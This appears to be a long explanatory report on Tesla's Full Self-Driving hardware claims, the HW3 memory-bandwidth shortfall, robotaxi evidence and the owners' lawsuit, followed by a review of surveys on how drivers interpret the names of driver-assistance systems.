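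Answering an owner at the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk agreed that HW3 owners who had bought the package could transfer it to a new HW4 car and would receive a discount. He did not say how large the discount would be, when it would start or who would qualify. WinFuture reports that he did not announce any computer replacements. In effect Tesla had withdrawn the remedy of replacing the computers in existing cars, and owners would have to buy another car to use the remedy it kept.

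Converting a car from HW3 to HW4 appears to be technically possible. An independent team converted a 2022 Model 3 in August 2026, according to the Chinese motoring site 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). The team changed the computer, bypassed some of the car's electronic controls and reused the camera cables with adapters, but every camera needed replacing. When the news came out, the car could drive, but only the first new camera was working. The team had shown that the parts would fit, but not yet that the car could drive itself as well as a factory-built HW4 car.

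Cost probably explains much of Tesla's reluctance. The same report cites an outside analyst's estimate that Tesla would charge $3,000 to $5,000 for a conversion. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 HW3 owners bought the package, out of roughly 4 million cars with the computer. If each conversion cost Tesla as much as the analyst thinks it would charge, converting the buyers' cars would cost $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion, and converting all 4 million, as Musk suggested in April, would cost $12 billion to $20 billion. Tesla's free cash flow in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.4 billion.

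### Why memory bandwidth mattered

Musk's explanation in April was that "memory bandwidth is the choke point" for the kind of neural network that Tesla now uses, an autoregressive transformer. This kind of network produces its output in steps, and at each step it reads nearly all of its stored values from memory. The number of steps per second therefore cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the network's size in memory, however fast the processor is.

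A made-up example shows how this affects a moving car. If a network occupies 1 GB and must be read from memory ten times for each driving decision, HW4, at 224 GB/s, could make about 22 decisions a second, while HW3, at 28 GB/s, could make fewer than three. At 100 km/h, the HW4 car would travel a little over a metre between decisions and the HW3 car about ten metres. Engineers can make HW3 decide as often as HW4 by making its network eight times smaller, but a smaller network generally drives worse, so software could reduce this weakness but not remove it.

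Tesla has changed its explanation of why HW3 fell short. It used to say that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected, according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the December 2026 meeting, Musk instead blamed a flaw in the chip. He said that part of the chip's network controller, which Tesla had licensed from another company, had cut the effective bandwidth to an eighth of HW4's, when the design called for a third. By that account, HW3 delivers about 28 GB/s, some 40% of the figure Tesla published in 2019.

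If Musk is right, HW3 cars lacked both the hardware needed for self-driving and the hardware Tesla had meant to install. This makes Tesla's 2019 forecast look more honest, since its engineers may have been planning around a chip that worked, but it does not make the forecast correct. A working HW3 chip would still have had only about a third of HW4's bandwidth, and Tesla has not yet released unsupervised driving to customers with HW4. Musk also said the HW3 board had about 4% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, so bandwidth may not have been the only limit.

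Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the flaw, so it is unclear whether the claim was a bad forecast or one that Tesla kept making after it knew of the problem. The hardware sentence stayed on the Autopilot page until August 2024. If engineers had measured the bandwidth by 2020, for example, Tesla used the claim to sell the package for four years after its own measurements had undermined it.

### What the software has delivered

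Customers have received a good deal of software since 2016, all of it at Level 2.

| When | What buyers of the package could use | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | Lane holding, cruise control, and Enhanced Autopilot's features for parking and highways | 2 |
| October 2020 | New driving software, for some customers, that also stopped at red lights | 2 |
| By 2025 | Recognition of stop signs and traffic lights; automatic steering on city streets | 2 |
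| June 2026 | V14 Lite, for HW3 cars | 2 |
| November 2026 | V15, for HW4 cars | 2 |
| Planned for the second quarter of 2027 | Unsupervised driving for HW4 cars inside robotaxi zones | 4, if it arrives |

The largest gap is between the last two rows. Up to V15, Tesla could release a feature that made mistakes, because it expected the driver to catch them. For Level 4, the company has to be confident that the car doesn't need the driver at all. A car could therefore improve every year for a decade, as these have, without its owner ever being able to look away from the road.

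Zachary Shahan, who edits CleanTechnica, bought Tesla's Full Self-Driving package in mid-2019, when Musk was promising "feature complete" self-driving by the end of that year. In CleanTechnica's *What's the Status of Class Action Lawsuit on Tesla Full Self Driving?* he writes that the software was "approximately useless" to him over the next six and a half years and that his car has earned him nothing as a robotaxi. But Taneja told investors in April 2026 that nearly 1.3 million customers were paying for the package and that fewer subscribers were cancelling. Shahan judged it as the self-driving system Tesla had led him to expect, while many newer customers are probably judging it as driver assistance.

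V15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026, still as a supervised system, according to 新浪汽车's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). So an HW3 owner who accepts Musk's December offer and buys a new car will still have to watch the road.

### Robotaxis as evidence for HW4

Tesla's best evidence for any version of the hardware claim is its taxi service. In October 2025 Tesla told investors that its cars had driven a quarter of a million unsupervised miles in Austin and more than a million supervised miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). An analyst on that month's call noted that Tesla had removed the safety driver in Austin. The fleet consists of Model Ys, which ordinary customers can buy, and Cybercabs.

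Elluswamy said in April that the taxis ran variants of V14.3, a software version customers were also using. If a Model Y with HW4 can carry passengers around Dallas with no one supervising, then HW4 is sufficient for driving there, at least at whatever level of safety the service achieves. There was never comparable evidence from cars with HW2 or HW3.

This is still well short of what Tesla claimed. The service covers parts of a few cities, which is Level 4, whereas Musk spoke of Level 5 in 2016. Tesla also chose the areas. Musk said that Tesla would release unsupervised driving to customers gradually, one area at a time, because of complex junctions, bad road markings and "a lot of weather challenges". Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026) reports that Tesla expects the Cybercab, a purpose-built taxi, to begin replacing the Model Ys in the fleet. A good record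 for the service would then be less direct evidence of what customers' Model Ys can do.

The safety of the taxis is hard to judge. Musk said in April that the expansion had not caused a single accident or injury, and Elluswamy said that there had been "zero incidents". But Elluswamy was answering a shareholder's question that mentioned recent incident filings with the federal road-safety regulator, so he may have been using a narrow definition of an incident. Customers have driven nearly 10 billion miles, with a human supervising who could correct the car's mistakes. Those miles measure how safe the car and driver are together, not how safe the car is alone.

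People are also still involved in the service. In the Bay Area, at least as of October 2025, a human supervised every ride. In Texas the cars sometimes get stuck. Musk described taxis that were too cautious to cross railway lines, or that waited at a red light that never changed. In Austin about a dozen queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo car had hit. Musk called these problems of convenience and said that the car needs no mobile or Wi-Fi connection to drive safely. That may be true, but a car that blocks a junction presumably needs a person to sort it out. In a privately owned car, that would be the owner, who might be asleep in the back.

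Tesla's timetable has also slipped again. In April 2026 Musk guessed that customers would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter of the year, but by October the target was the second quarter of 2027. Musk said in April that Tesla knew of major improvements to the software and wanted to finish them before releasing it widely. This is a sensible reason for delay, but Tesla gave similar reasons while HW3 was failing.

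Electrek sees another warning about HW4 in its planned upgrade, AI4 Plus, which will have twice the memory. It asks why Tesla would upgrade a computer that is already good enough, and suggests that Tesla's engineers find HW4's memory limiting. Musk instead said that HW4's parts would eventually become so old that Tesla would be keeping a factory open just to make them, and that the upgrade would use a newer generation of memory. Carmakers do replace components for such reasons, so AI4 Plus alone is weak evidence against HW4. The evidence would become strong if Tesla released software that ran on AI4 Plus but not on HW4, as it did with V14, which ran on HW4 but not on HW3.

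### The owners' engineering evidence

In the California owners' lawsuit, an expert witness, Vince Socci, reviewed the sensors and computers in Tesla's cars and testified that the sensors in all versions could not perform in bad weather. He also cited difficulty in challenging and unexpected driving environments. The owners argue that the cars lack the combination of sensors needed for a high level of automation, including lidar and other sensors that do not rely on vision.

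Socci supported this by pointing out that Tesla had never demonstrated a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its cars and had not obtained the certifications it would need for driverless testing in California. The owners also rely on Tesla's failure to apply to the state for approval at Level 3 or above. Tesla submitted no expert to rebut Socci's view that these points applied to all the cars alike.

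That silence is weaker evidence than it might seem. In August 2025 the court was deciding whether owners with different hardware could prove their case together, which depended only on whether the same evidence would apply to all of them. It did not decide whether Socci was right about the sensors.

The weather argument is strong against Tesla's claims about Level 5, because cars whose sensors fail in ordinary bad weather cannot reach that level. It is much weaker against a Level 4 system, whose maker may limit it to fair weather. Tesla's website promised self-driving in "almost all circumstances", which falls between the two levels, and how much rain or fog that phrase covers is a matter of judgment. Human drivers also slow down or stop when they cannot see.

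The argument that self-driving cars need lidar is somewhat weaker since the order. Tesla's Model Y taxis, which use cameras rather than lidar, now carry passengers in Texas without a safety driver. Other sensors might make a car safer or able to drive in more places, but it is no longer plausible that a car needs lidar to drive itself at all.

The missing application in California is ambiguous. A company with a working system would have good reason to apply in a state where it has so many customers, and one that never applies probably doesn't think its system would pass. But it might also prefer to start in Texas, where the rules are more flexible. The application covers the whole system, including the software, so its absence can't show whether the hardware was at fault. At most, it shows that Tesla had no finished self-driving car to submit, which nobody disputes.

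The owners also argue that the sensors were inadequate even for the driver-assistance features, that the package therefore had no value, and that Tesla should refund the full price. This is the least convincing part of their case, because many people now pay for those features every month. But features can be worth paying for without being safe or reliable, and Tesla will have to answer the claim with evidence about the cars as they were when the owners paid.

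Musk's statements since the order have helped the owners more than Socci's report did. Socci gave an outsider's reasons for doubting all the hardware versions, but in April 2026 Musk, the chief executive, said outright that one of them was incapable of full self-driving, and in December he blamed a defect in its chip.

### One buyer's $8,000

We can work out fairly closely what a buyer like Thomas LoSavio, the lead plaintiff, has received for the $8,000 he paid in early 2017.

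By 2019, Enhanced Autopilot, which cost $5,000, included working features for highway driving and parking. Buyers who had paid $3,000 for the FSD package were still waiting for most of its software, and Tesla had not made the cross-country drive it had promised. Tesla had also begun fitting a new computer, HW3, because it no longer thought the one it had described as sufficient in 2016 was enough for self-driving.

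By 2022 the buyer was entitled to a free HW3 computer. The package now included software that could respond to traffic lights, and Tesla had given some customers software for city streets. All of this software was Level 2. Since January, new customers had been paying $12,000 for the same package, more than the buyer had paid. LoSavio says he discovered the alleged fraud in April 2022, more than five years after he paid.

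By December 2026 the car was nearly ten years old, and if its owner had accepted the free upgrade, it had an HW3 computer, which Musk says cannot drive unsupervised. The best new software the owner could hope for was a cut-down release such as V14 Lite, since V15 ran only on HW4 and Musk would not promise it for HW3. Nearly four years earlier, Bishop (2023), in *Tesla HW4 is around the corner, but no retrofitting is possible*, had warned owners of older cars not to expect the newer equipment, and so far they had not received it.

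Tesla's only new offer to this owner was to let them move the package to another Tesla at a discount of unknown size. Tesla had not said whether a car built with HW2 and later upgraded to HW3 would qualify. The new car could not be another Model S, because Tesla had stopped building them that spring to make room for its Optimus robots.

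## What do drivers think the names of these systems mean?

Buyers usually saw the hardware claim next to a product name. Tesla has sold driver assistance as "Autopilot" and as "Full Self-Driving Capability", and researchers have studied the first name much more than the second. People who know only a system's name expect more of "Autopilot" than of its rivals. Among regular users, the effect of the name is harder to separate from the effect of how the car behaves. In one survey of users, the most trusting group drove Cadillacs with "Super Cruise".

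### Five names over the telephone

In October and November 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, phoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two names, chosen at random from five that carmakers were then using for Level 2 systems, and asked whether particular activities would be safe while each system was switched on. The interviewers did not say which company made a system or what it could do, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

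About 800 people judged each name. Because chance decided who heard which name, any difference too large for sampling error should come from the names themselves. Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, gives the share of drivers who thought each activity safe:

| Activity | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
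|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger | 68% | 60% | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Adjusting the stereo | 58% | 55% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Hands off the steering wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Foot not near the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Talking on a mobile phone | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
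| Reading | 8% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Using a laptop or tablet | 7% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

More drivers thought each activity was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name, except that "Super Cruise" tied with it on keeping a foot away from the pedals. The gap was largest for letting go of the wheel, which nearly half of the drivers thought was safe with "Autopilot", 15 percentage points more than for the next name. The sampling error on that gap is about five points either way.

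The napping figures are based on far fewer people. Roughly 48 drivers thought napping was safe with "Autopilot", and roughly 24 thought so for each of the other names. The difference is probably real, since the figure was 3% for all four other names. But for each system, well over nine in ten drivers did not think it was safe to sleep.

The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because IIHS did not ask about the same activities in a car with no system. Around a third of the drivers did not call even talking to a passenger safe, so many of them were evidently judging strictly or were unsure what the system did. Comparing the names is more useful, because whatever made people cautious applied to all five.

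The names also led some people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a warning, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. But only 27% thought it was safe to let go with "Super Cruise", compared with 48% for "Autopilot", which required hands on the wheel.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) concluded that names influence what drivers think is safe, but acknowledged that a name alone cannot teach anyone to use a system. The drivers surveyed said they would consult a variety of sources before using one. Buyers see the name on a sales page with pictures, a price and some qualifiers, and Tesla's page also included the hardware claim. The telephone survey isolates the effect of the name very well, but it can't show what impression the whole page leaves, which is the focus of the Federal Trade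 Commission's test for deception. Measuring that impression takes an experiment with fuller descriptions, like the AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system*, which trained 90 drivers on a real system under an invented name.

### "Cruise", "Assist" and "pilot"

A year before the telephone survey, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked people online what they expected a system to do based on its name. *What's in a Name* (2017) reported that people associated names containing "Cruise" with lower levels of automation. This fits the cautious answers IIHS later got about "Super Cruise". Drivers have had cruise control for decades and know that it holds a speed and does little else.

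"Assist" caused a different problem. Some people seemed unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the driver was assisting the system. A buyer who reads the name the second way will have the wrong idea of who is responsible, even though the maker chose the name for its modesty.

The telephone survey suggests that the rest of the name also matters. Only 21% of drivers would take their hands off the wheel with "Traffic Jam Assist", compared with 33% with "ProPILOT Assist". "Pilot" may have raised expectations, or "Traffic Jam" may have lowered them by naming a single slow situation. The survey doesn't show which, because it didn't vary the names one word at a time.

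*AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*, an older report in the AASHTO Journal, describes a poll of 1,003 drivers by AAA, the American motoring organisation. In the poll, 40% expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. This expectation is more relevant to self-driving claims than whether drivers think it is safe to text. But all three examples contain "pilot", and AAA's figure has no comparison group that heard a plainer name, so some of the 40% might have expected the same of any modern driver-assistance system.

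In the 2018 study *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible), with separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. In several cases the ratings did not match the technical definition of the term or what cars with that label could do. The separate rating for monitoring is useful because monitoring is what divides Level 2 from Level 3. Someone could know that Autopilot steers and brakes but be wrong about who has to watch the road.

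### Tesla's objection

Tesla replied that the telephone survey did not reflect the views of Tesla owners or others who had used Autopilot. It added that if IIHS objected to "Autopilot" it must presumably object to "Automobile" too (Sumagaysay, 2019, *Study*). Tesla was right about the sample, since only 9% to 20% of the drivers said they had at least one crash-avoidance feature, and even fewer had driven a car with a Level 2 system. IIHS answered that it wanted to learn how the general public understood the names.

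Tesla's objection is weak as a defence of its advertising, because people read advertisements before they buy, and those a name might mislead are usually not owners yet. The comparison with "Automobile" fails because hardly anyone now infers from that word that a car needs no driver, whereas almost half of the sample thought "Autopilot" made it safe to let go of the wheel. The objection does deserve an answer on road safety, since a misleading name would do much less harm if every buyer learned what the system can do from the manual and the dashboard.

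Tesla had some evidence that its owners learned what Autopilot required of them. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) describes an online survey of 675 German owners that a market research firm carried out for the company. Tesla reported that 98% understood that the driver must keep control at all times while using the system. It published the result in response to Germany's motor transport authority, which had asked it to stop using the name "Autopilot".

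The 98% figure offers limited reassurance. In October 2016, the month before Tesla published it, the authority had written to Tesla owners in Germany to tell them that Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and needed their constant attention, so many of the owners had probably read the correct answer not long before. The figure also measures whether owners knew the rule, and a driver can know that the maker expects them to watch the road and still believe that the car manages well enough without them.

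### What regular users thought was safe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports an IIHS survey of owners' beliefs and habits, conducted by telephone and online between January and November 2021. It covered about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of the Super Cruise users, 42% of the Autopilot users and 12% of the ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

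The question was a little narrower than the headline. The interviewers asked whether people ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision, and then on what kinds of road. Most who said yes meant free-flowing motorways, including 95% of the Super Cruise users and 75% of the Autopilot users who said yes. But 43% of these Autopilot users included slow local roads and 11% included bad weather, so about 18% of all Autopilot users would let the car drive unwatched on local streets. Most of the drivers who said yes were treating a Level 2 system as if it were Level 3 or 4 on a motorway, which is a serious mistake, but a smaller one than believing the car can drive itself anywhere.

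The researchers also used a list of activities much like the one in the telephone survey, so the answers can be compared. The table gives the share who thought each activity was safe with the system on, for drivers in 2018 who had heard only the name and for regular users in 2021.

| Activity | Autopilot: name only | Autopilot: users | Super Cruise: name only | Super Cruise: users | ProPILOT Assist: name only | ProPILOT Assist: users |
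|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel (users: for a few seconds) | 48% | 47% | 27% | 74% | 33% | 26% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 51% | 29% | 84% | 32% | 51% |
| Talking on a mobile phone | 34% | 38% | 26% | 63% | 26% | 19% |
| Texting | 16% | 32% | 9% | 60% | 9% | 14% |
| Watching a video | 8% | 16% | 4% | 17% | 4% | 5% |
| Reading | 8% | 12% | 3% | 14% | 3% | 7% |
| Sleeping | 6% | 7% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

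The figures for Autopilot users are about the same as or higher than those for people who had heard only the name, and twice as high for texting and watching videos. They should be clearly lower if owners knew better than the public. The two surveys differ in year, wording and sampling, so small gaps are not meaningful. Even so, the table does not support Tesla's suggestion that people with experience of Autopilot would have given more cautious answers.

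When the researchers asked the same Autopilot users about texting while driving, only 3% thought it safe with the system off, compared with 32% with it on. The system had changed their view of the risk, so it would be hard to attribute these answers to reckless people buying Teslas.

The Super Cruise results are hard to explain by the name alone. The name "Super Cruise" had made the public cautious, but the system's users were more willing than Autopilot users to look away, text and stop supervising. Some of their answers were correct, because Cadillac designed the system for hands-free driving on certain roads, but it did not design it for texting or looking away. IIHS also pointed to marketing, since television commercials showed Super Cruise drivers clapping along to a song. Buyers may learn more from such commercials than from a system's name.

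Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist make a better comparison because both required hands on the wheel. The gap between 42% and 12% is far too large to be due to chance, and it is in the direction the names would predict. But the systems and their owners also differed, so the gap isn't clean evidence about the names. Nissan's steering support stayed on when the driver adjusted the wheel, which may have kept people involved in the driving, whereas Autopilot's switched off. Tesla's users were more often men (71% against 52%) and more often under 35 (25% against 13%). Mueller and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effects of the design from those of the drivers.

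The sample is also unrepresentative. The researchers wanted regular users, so they left out 256 people who never or almost never switched the system on. This excluded anyone who had tried Autopilot, distrusted it and given up, so the 42% would be lower among all Tesla owners. Half of the Tesla group drove the Model X, an expensive car that sells in much smaller numbers than the Model 3.

### What owners thought their own system allowed

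Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, asked 1,260 owners between August 2023 and March 2024 whether their system let them drive with their hands off the wheel, and for how long. Unlike most questions in these surveys, this one had a right answer. General Motors (GM), which makes Cadillacs, and Ford allowed hands-free driving on certain roads, while the Tesla and Nissan systems in the survey did not.

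| Owners of | Designed for hands-free driving? | Thought it allowed 30 seconds or more hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes, on certain roads | 47% |
| GM Super Cruise | Yes, on certain roads | 34% |

Owners' beliefs had almost no connection with how their cars worked. Tesla owners were more likely than GM owners to think that they could drive hands-free for half a minute, although only the GM owners could. This surprised the researchers because GM and Ford advertise hands-free driving heavily. The owners all had some familiarity with their systems. To enter the survey, they had to use the system at least sometimes and find three pieces of information on a picture of its display, a test that 1,491 others failed.

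The names might explain part of the pattern, since "Autopilot" again produced more confidence than "Super Cruise". But BlueCruise also has "Cruise" in its name, and its owners were as confident as Tesla's. Habit explains the pattern at least as well. About 81% of the Tesla owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel at least sometimes, and someone who regularly does this without trouble may conclude that the system permits it.

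The owners who answered may not be typical, because they all came from online panels. The GM owners' average age was 39, whereas 61% of the Cadillac owners in the 2021 survey, most of whom were reached by telephone, were 55 or older. GM put Super Cruise into more models in the three years between the surveys, but that may not fully explain such a large difference in age.

Interviews show in more detail how Tesla drivers think, but not how many think that way. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 Autopilot users, most of whom also had FSD Beta, the test version of Tesla's city-driving software. The drivers were recruited from Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men. They switched the system off when they expected it to fail, when it steered erratically or ran red lights, or when its behaviour embarrassed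 them in front of other road users. People who take over before a red light do not believe that the car can drive itself.

Yet the researchers' earlier work on Autopilot users also described drivers who stopped paying attention, turned the wheel slightly to fool the car's monitoring, or slept. So drivers can have a low opinion of the software in town and still trust it too much on a motorway. Tesla's warnings didn't prevent this, even though the company had emailed people in the FSD Beta programme that the software might malfunction at the worst moment and that they should not become complacent.

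Nearly all this research concerns Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues excluded the FSD package from their survey, and IIHS asked its 2021 sample only about Autopilot. Since 2021 Tesla has released city-street driving to many more customers and added "(Supervised)" to the package's name in the United States. The 2018 and 2021 surveys therefore record how drivers understood an older, simpler product. Software that makes fewer mistakes may since have made owners more trusting, and the word "Supervised" may have made some of them more careful, but the older surveys can't show which effect is larger.

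### Opinions and behaviour

IIHS acknowledged in 2019 that what people think is safe does not predict what they will do. Among regular users in 2021, though, opinions and reported habits corresponded. Some 44% of the Autopilot users said they texted at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 18% with it off. The figures for keeping both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds were 40% and 14%.

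Drivers' misunderstandings persisted even after they had seen the system fail. Of the Autopilot users, 48% said that the car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, and 84% had received a warning to look at the road or hold the wheel. A few admitted to getting around the warnings, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

These are still people's own accounts. Some drivers will not admit to sleeping at the wheel, and others may exaggerate. To find out what drivers do, researchers have to observe them over time. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Later in that trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes or hands off the task when using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving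 manually.

A trial like this measures behaviour, which a survey can't, but it cannot show whether a different name would have changed anything, because every volunteer used a system with the same name. It does suggest that attention slips as drivers get used to a system, even one whose name includes "Assist". A driver who understands the name on the first day may still be looking at their phone by the fourth week.

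### What the public means by "self-driving"

Surveys of product names don't show what buyers think "self-driving" itself means. Since 2021, the market research firm J.D. Power has tested this by asking about a general phrase. In J.D. Power (2021), 4,000 American vehicle owners read seven descriptions and chose the one they thought defined a "fully automated self-driving vehicle". Of these owners, 37% chose one of the two descriptions J.D. Power counted as correct, compared with the 29% expected from random guessing. Another 55% chose a description of driver assistance.

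People who said they knew more about the subject did slightly worse, at 32%. In the same survey, 19% of all respondents and 16% of Tesla owners believed they could already buy a fully self-driving car. When J.D. Power asked people who believed this what came to mind, they mentioned "Tesla" most often.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called J.D. Power's main question nonsense in a Streetsblog op-ed (2021). The question used "self-driving", a term SAE advises against. One of the two answers marked as correct described Level 4, which SAE says nobody should call fully automated. Koopman argued that ordinary buyers had little hope if specialists could not write the question properly.

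Koopman is right that the survey was a poor test of SAE's terms, but it is more useful as evidence of how people use the words. If more than half of vehicle owners really use "fully automated self-driving" for a car that needs a driver, the result helps a company in Tesla's position, because a buyer who thinks "self-driving" means steering and braking under supervision gets roughly what they expected from a Level 2 package. The buyer at risk is one who knows what engineers mean by the term and believes the seller. The share of owners who use the term loosely may be lower than 55%, since some people probably guessed or described the most advanced car they knew of.

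JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% of 2,898 vehicle owners surveyed in April 2026 identified full automation correctly, up from 43% in 2024. Robotaxis may explain some of the improvement, because people in several cities can now see a car with nobody in the driving seat. Despite the improvement, the firm's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024, and fewer than one in four people said they would be comfortable riding in one.

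This improvement makes the wording of car advertisements more important. As more buyers come to understand that a fully self-driving car needs no driver, more of them will expect that from a product with "Full Self-Driving" in its name. The same wording could therefore mislead a larger share of people in 2026 than it did in 2021.

Buyers may also be poor judges of their own understanding. AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) covers 3,466 drivers recruited online. New-car buyers rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centring more highly than used-car buyers did, but researchers found no such difference when they tested both groups. Both had a moderate but incomplete grasp of the systems. Almost three quarters of the buyers had tried to learn about their car's adaptive cruise control, mostly by driving with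 it or reading the manual.

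## Do qualifiers and explanations correct the impression?

A carmaker can add a qualifier to an ambitious name or explain the system in a booklet, a video or a dashboard message. Both help, but some people still overestimate the system. In a British survey, 32% of people thought a driver could let go of the wheel with "Full Self-Driving" on, and 22% thought so when the name included "(Supervised)". But with either name, 44% underestimated how attentive the driver must be. In an American experiment, nearly all the drivers learned that they had to watch the road, but those given upbeat training materials still thought the car could do things it couldn't.

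### What the British public made of the names

The UK's Department for Transport commissioned the research company Ipsos to find out how well the public understands the terms carmakers use for automated driving. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the answers of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, whom Ipsos surveyed online from 28 to 31 March 2025. Ipsos recruited them from a panel of volunteers and used quotas and weights to match the UK population on age, gender, region, education and occupation. About four-fifths were drivers.

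As in the American telephone survey of 2018, respondents judged the names without a description of the systems. But Ipsos included the name of Tesla's FSD package, with and without its qualifier. It asked how much attention the person in the driver's seat must pay with each feature on, and how much legal responsibility that person has. Ipsos counted "full" as the right answer to both questions for every system in this table, but cautioned that this may not reflect the law.

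| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention (right) | Don't know | Driver has full legal responsibility (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% | 45% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% | 47% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% | 45% |
| Super Cruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% | 38% |

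Fewer people were wrong about Super Cruise and BlueCruise, but mainly because more people said they didn't know. Among those who gave an answer about attention, roughly half were right for these two systems, compared with about 45% for "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and 43% for "Full Self-Driving". Tesla's names still had the lowest share of right answers, but the gap was smaller than in the raw figures.

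More people answered correctly about legal responsibility than about attention, so some evidently believed that a driver could pay less than full attention and still be fully responsible. But fewer than half answered the responsibility question correctly for any of these names. For "Full Self-Driving", 7% thought the driver had no responsibility, 17% thought the driver had some, 8% thought the driver and the car shared it, and 23% didn't know. With "(Supervised)" added, only 2% thought the driver had none, but 21% thought the driver had some.

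Ipsos also asked what the person in the driver's seat can do while a system is on, and added the name "Co-pilot" to this part of the survey. The table gives the share who wrongly thought each activity was possible, then the share who didn't know.

| Activity | Autopilot | Co-pilot | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take hands off the wheel | 35%, 30% | 22%, 31% | 32%, 29% | 22%, 29% |
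| Watch TV on the built-in screen | 15%, 29% | 12%, 27% | 18%, 27% | 13%, 26% |
| Use a hand-held phone | 15%, 24% | 11%, 26% | 18%, 26% | 12%, 26% |
| Sleep or drink alcohol | 5%, 14% | 5%, 18% | 8%, 19% | 5%, 20% |

Here too, "Autopilot" led more people than any other name to think they could let go of the wheel, while "Full Self-Driving" led to the most errors about everything else. Most respondents knew that nobody may sleep or drink at the wheel, but 8% of the sample, about 175 people, believed that "Full Self-Driving" allowed one or the other.

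Small differences between the names are unreliable because the questions were worded differently. Ipsos asked what the driver "is allowed to" do with Autopilot but what the driver "can" do with the other three systems, and some people may have taken "can" to mean what is physically possible. The comparison between the two versions of Tesla's name is not affected, because Ipsos used "can" for both.

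### How much "Supervised" changed, and for whom

The qualifier cut errors about permitted activities by roughly a third. On attention, it mostly moved people from one wrong answer to another. The share who thought the system needed no attention fell by eight percentage points, but the share who chose "some attention" rose by seven, and the share who answered correctly rose by only three.

Ipsos counted "none" and "some" as equally wrong, so its total of wrong answers didn't change, and Moss and colleagues concluded that the qualifier does not necessarily make the name clearer. The qualifier helps a little more than this suggests, since a driver who expects to take over now and then is safer than one who expects to do nothing. But Ipsos defined "some attention" as being ready to take over in some situations, which is close to the user's role at Level 3. So about two in five people understood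 "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" as a more capable product than the Level 2 system Tesla sells under that name.

The word "supervised" also doesn't specify who supervises or how closely. A driver supervising a car at motorway speed cannot look at a phone for a minute, as a parent supervising a child in a playground can. This ambiguity may explain the many "some attention" answers, but Ipsos did not ask people what they took the word to mean.

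The survey may not measure the qualifier's effect accurately, because everyone rated the plain name first and the qualified name right after. The comparison probably drew attention to the added word, and a buyer who sees only the longer name might notice it less. Some respondents may instead have repeated their first answer, which would hide part of the effect. Ipsos could have avoided both problems by showing each name to a different, randomly chosen group.

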